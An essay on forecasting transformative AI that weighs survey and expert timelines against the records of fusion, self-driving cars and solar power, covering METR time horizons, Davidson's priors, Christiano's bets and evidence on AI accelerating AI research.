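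People who answered an online survey about AI progress in 2025 did rather well. They were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030, much earlier than the researchers' or the panel's. Their accuracy about 2025 doesn't show that the earlier date is right, because Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

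These scores are not independent. The olympiad, FrontierMath and Navier–Stokes are all mathematics, and a forecaster who underestimated one would probably have underestimated the others. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Copying, definitions and incentives

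When several forecasters revise their dates together, they may be responding to the same news or to each other. The AI Futures Project published its new dates on 10 November 2026, Patel followed on the 13th, and Croxton's article appeared on the 19th. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as its largest influence. If Sentinel relied on the same report, the two revisions should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Patel's reason was partly different, since it included the mathematical results, which were public.

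Some questions ask forecasters to predict each other's judgments. For general AI, the expert panel forecasts when most of its members will agree that it exists. *Introducing LEAP* reported that, in the panel's first wave, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match. Someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario and still be almost certain that the majority would not. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute reworded its report.

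Copying is a weaker explanation for the jump in the researchers' forecasts between 2022 and 2023, because they answered separately and had little reason to match anyone else. However, most had presumably seen the same chatbots.

Changing the definition of a milestone can make a forecast appear to jump, or hide part of a real jump. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces an older questionnaire that asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts asks about machines that are better and cheaper at every task, a milestone that should come later even if nobody's opinion changes. At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expected in April that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2028, and by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The researcher is harder to build, so the change of milestone makes the jump in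 his forecast look smaller than it was.

Other forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the report doesn't define the term. Benaich normally grades himself strictly. He counted only two of the previous year's ten predictions as fully correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Without a definition, it is unclear how he could grade this one.

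Incentives are harder to rule out. AI companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress, as fusion companies do. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance after spelling out what the prediction would mean. The AI Futures Project has no product to sell, but it wants governments and companies to slow AI down, and a nearer date makes that case more urgent. Its November update calls for a slowdown alongside the new dates. However, its members do not simply publish whatever suits their cause. In 2025 they moved their dates later, which was embarrassing for a group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*.

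## Whether the three records carry over to transformative AI

People draw at least four conflicting lessons about AI from these records. Fusion suggests that predicted dates will keep slipping. Self-driving cars suggest that impressive demonstrations come years before a reliable product, and ignition suggests that a long disappointment can end within months. People who compare AI with solar panels expect a steady trend that they can extend.

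### Discounting AI dates like fusion dates

Essays that use fusion and self-driving cars to argue for a long wait seldom say how much longer than forecast the wait should be. The fusion record gives a rough figure. In statements since 2000, the predicted date for a demonstration plant slipped by about 0.43 years for every year that passed. If that continues, the actual wait will be the stated wait divided by 0.57, so a stated wait of 20 years means about 35. At the same rate of slippage, the expert panel's median date for general AI would move from 2050 to about 2068.

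Applying the same method to AI's own record gives the opposite correction. In 2016 the median AI researcher thought machines that beat people at every task were 45 years away, and in 2023 the median was 24 years. The estimate fell three years for every year that passed, and a straight line through the two points reaches zero in 2031. That date is unreliable, because most of the fall came in one jump. But anyone who applies fusion's slope to AI needs a reason to give AI's own slope less weight. The best reason is probably that AI forecasts looked just like fusion forecasts for their first sixty years.

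The main objection to applying these records to AI is that effort on AI has grown exponentially, while US spending on fusion fell. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring success. After 64 years of constant spending, another ten years add a fifth of a doubling, whereas ten years add 20 doublings if effort doubles twice a year.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates how this changes the odds. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. By AGI he means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. Each unit of effort counts as a trial that might have produced AGI.

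Laplace's rule of succession is the obvious formula to use, but it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1/N, based on how long other ambitious technologies took. In the central case N is 300. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + n)

If a trial is a calendar year, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of 16 more failures, through the end of 2036, is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

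Now let a trial be a doubling of the computing power that goes into the largest AI systems. Suppose, in round numbers, that this power doubled once a year on average until 2020 and doubles twice a year afterwards. There are still 64 failures, but 32 trials now fit in before the end of 2036, so the chance rises to 32/395, or 8.1%. Davidson counts smaller percentage increases as trials and sets the starting chance differently, which gives 15%. Davidson's overall estimate, which averages several versions and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, is 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%.

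By these calculations, 64 years without AGI lower its yearly chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364, so the long failure to build it proves little. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The starting chance is a weak point, however. One of the comparisons behind it is a list of 11 technologies that scientists set out to build and eventually did, after a median of 75 years. AI research will be 75 years old in 2031. But because the list includes only successes, it can't be used to estimate how often such attempts fail.

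The method also ignores everything AI can already do. Updating the same calculation to the end of 2026 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 when measured in calendar years and 5.1% when measured in computing power. Both are lower than in 2020, because the only new evidence included is six more years without AGI. Davidson lists this omission of other evidence as a weakness and accepts that some people will consider that evidence the most important. The priors are a good answer to the claim that decades of failure mean AGI is far off, but they are a poor forecast in 2026.

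### Extending the trend

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, which later estimated Anthropic's speed-up. It timed people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the horizon's historical doubling time as about 210 days, falling to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

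This looks like a learning curve, and forecasters have treated it as one. In January 2026 the best published horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes extending the long-run trend to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raising the forecast to 24 in case progress had sped up. Within weeks METR measured a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too low.

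The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

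The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent pace, an error of that size moves a predicted date by only about five months.

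In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a constant rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to additional computing power and organisational investment.

If the trend in METR's horizon holds, a twelvefold disagreement about which horizon is transformative moves the forecast date by only one to two years. This weakens the usual objection that a trend in scores doesn't show which score is transformative. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach a month of human work (about 170 hours) in spring 2027 and a year of work (2,000 hours) in summer 2028. With the older doubling time of 210 days, the dates are spring 2028 and spring 2030.

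It matters far more whether any horizon measures the right thing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have come from that easier increase.

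METR's original tasks also had answers that a computer could check. The update added open-ended tasks, such as designing a new test of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is an improvement, but two verbal ratings are not enough to estimate a doubling time.

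### Expecting the self-driving pattern

When Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy in October 2025, Karpathy said that AI agents would take a decade, not a year. Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this forecast depends on a demanding definition of an agent, something like an employee or intern that a company would hire. Karpathy expected software to need the same long series of reliability improvements as driving, because mistakes in serious software can do great harm, as they can in driving. Fortune (2025) reported Karpathy's warning that many companies were exaggerating what their agents could do.

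The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a further delay after the technology works. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people and institutions adapt slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings around it.

Karpathy's claim about interns got an early test in September 2026, 11 months after the interview, when OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". The company meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Few managers would be happy with an intern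 who needed that much help, so Karpathy's forecast is still open.

Christiano gave a good reply to the self-driving comparison in 2023. Driving is a long series of quick decisions that the driver can't take back, whereas programmers can run tests and review their work. Suppose an AI system completes a task 46% of the time, its failures are independent and a test reliably recognises success. Four attempts will then produce at least one good result 91% of the time.

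This advantage depends on how good the test is. If the test wrongly passes one failure in ten, about 10% of the accepted results are wrong, however many attempts the system makes. Proofs are the best case, since a computer can check every step. Choosing which research to do next is close to the worst, because the result may not be clear for months.

OpenAI's newer figures allow a rough comparison of average performance with reliability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of researchers' tasks that agents completed without human help, by how long a person would have needed:

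| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated task length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations that assume the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. On that assumption, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. We would expect this from the self-driving record, but the estimate is fragile. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the last figure would be 28 minutes. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and harder assignments would hide some of the improvement.

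*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. For the same models, the 80% horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. If performance on real work improved as quickly as test scores, dates based on the chart would be less than two years too early. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and if so, the error has no fixed size. He acknowledges that some real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate however capable the model was.

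### Christiano's two 30% forecasts

After losing his bets on ten cities in July 2023, Christiano compared self-driving cars with AI. He thought in hindsight that about 30% would have been a reasonable forecast for the cars, and he gave transformative AI about the same chance of arriving by July 2033. He meant AI systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would have.

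The two forecasts had very different support. Christiano had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI and very few thinking about cars. People who worked on the cars thought 30% was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. Losing the bets made him trust sceptics a little more, but not enough to go below 30%.

Waymo's growth since then makes the moderate forecast for cars look better than the sceptical one. With a constant hazard rate, a 30% chance over the 7.25 years from April 2016 implies a median arrival date of 2030, and a 10% chance implies about 2064. On the strictest count, the tenth large city opened to everyone in October 2026, after 10.5 years. That date is 2.4 times as likely under the 30% forecast as under the 10% forecast, and about as likely under Christiano's original 60% forecast as under the 30% one. One case and a crude model are weak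 evidence, but they suggest that an optimist who loses a bet can still have made a more accurate forecast than most of the people who won it.

If transformative AI has not arrived by July 2033, a delay of a few years will therefore be as good an explanation as a delay of decades. The two events also belong to different stages of a technology's development. Robotaxis in ten cities are a first service, and they had little effect on the US economy. Christiano's definition of transformative AI requires an enormous economic effect, so AI could pass the equivalent of the ten-city test years before it becomes transformative.

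### Expecting a late, sudden crossing

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI systems scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The March score was as misleading about how close AI systems were to solving the puzzles as the 2019 fusion yield was about how close fusion was to ignition.

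But a percentage score makes smooth progress look sudden. Suppose the odds of success started at 1 to 99 and roughly doubled every month. The monthly scores would be about 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 23, 38, 54 and 70%. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore consistent with eight months of steady improvement without a breakthrough. The gap between 70% and 100% also shows how much the result depends on the software around the model.

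Forecasters who expect AI to cross a threshold like fusion ignition usually have a stronger reason than test scores, which is that better systems could speed up the research that produces still better ones. This would be similar to the feedback in fusion fuel, which ignites because the heat from each reaction causes more reactions.

A simple model of how AI could speed up AI research uses the same formula as self-heating in fusion. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the research work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to an f of 0.41. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.95 would double research speed from 10 to 20 times the old pace.

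In late 2013, self-heating was doubling the yield at the National Ignition Facility, but ignition was still eight or nine years away. A twofold effect shows that the feedback exists but not how fast f will rise. In AI research, f may also have a ceiling. If researchers spend 30% of their time waiting for computer experiments, and AI can't shorten that wait, it can't speed up their work by more than a factor of 3.3. OpenAI expects limits of this kind. By August 2026 its researchers were getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, but the company said overall progress would probably rise more slowly than such figures.

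### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of the recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold figure that moved several forecasts in November. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors.) But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

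The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers the best alternative explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

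If a training method caused a single acceleration, Anthropic's progress should stay at about its new pace, but if AI is increasingly doing the research, the pace should keep rising. The few data points after October are too few to show which explanation is right, though another year of results probably could.

Asking the researchers is not a good substitute. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

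Google DeepMind has made mixed statements about whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% represented 12% of the research work, the simple model would give a speed-up of only 14%, which could easily go undetected in a noisy index. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The statements may refer to different periods. If they don't, the October figures deserve more weight, because an executive has good commercial reasons to describe the company as part of the race.

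### What makes AI different from the three cases

AI was useful long before anyone could call it transformative. A fusion programme earns nothing until it can sell electricity, so its progress depends on continued funding from governments and investors. AI companies have paying customers whose money supports further research, which makes a long decline in effort, like the one in US fusion after 1982, less likely. Among the three cases, the closest equivalent to these early AI products is driver assistance, but it brought in far less money, and most of the companies that tried to build robotaxis had nothing else to sell.

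AI also has many thresholds. A system can be good enough to prove theorems and still be unable to run a research project or repair a boiler. AI will reach the threshold for different jobs in different years, much as solar power became the cheapest option in some countries a decade before others. AI could therefore transform the economy without most people agreeing on the year it arrived. But under Karnofsky's definition, AI could qualify as transformative through science alone, while still being unable to do most other jobs.

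The feedback from AI to AI research has no parallel in the other cases, since no tokamak did the engineering for its successor. If the feedback is real and continues, the hazard rate rises with every improvement. If that rise is exponential, Ord's reason for expecting the date to slip no longer applies, and a fusion-style discount would be wrong even for a forecaster who knew only that the technology had not arrived. If computing power or human judgement limits the feedback, some of the discount should still apply.

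### How to read the next forecast update

These rules should help with any new date for advanced AI:

- Compare forecasts of the same event by the same calendar year. The quantum computing panel's ten-year odds rose between 2022 and 2024, but its odds for 2035 did not.
- Find out what level of effort the date assumes. The 1976 fusion plan gave dates from 1990 to "perhaps never", depending on the budget. An AI forecast that assumes computing power will keep doubling should move later if investment stalls.
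- Look for success rates on real work, at the reliability the job needs. A Waymo car drove Karpathy around perfectly in about 2014, six years before the public could ride without a driver.
- Don't take a low score as evidence of a long wait. The National Ignition Facility's yield barely changed between 2017 and 2019, and the fuel ignited in 2021.
- When several forecasters revise their dates together, count the separate pieces of evidence and not the forecasters. In November 2026 much of the movement came from one METR estimate.
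- Be careful about judging a whole field by one company. People did this when Cruise closed, and Anthropic's acceleration may likewise be partly its own.
- For precautions that take years, pay more attention to the chance of an early arrival than to the median. Banks that have to protect their records from quantum codebreaking are in this position.
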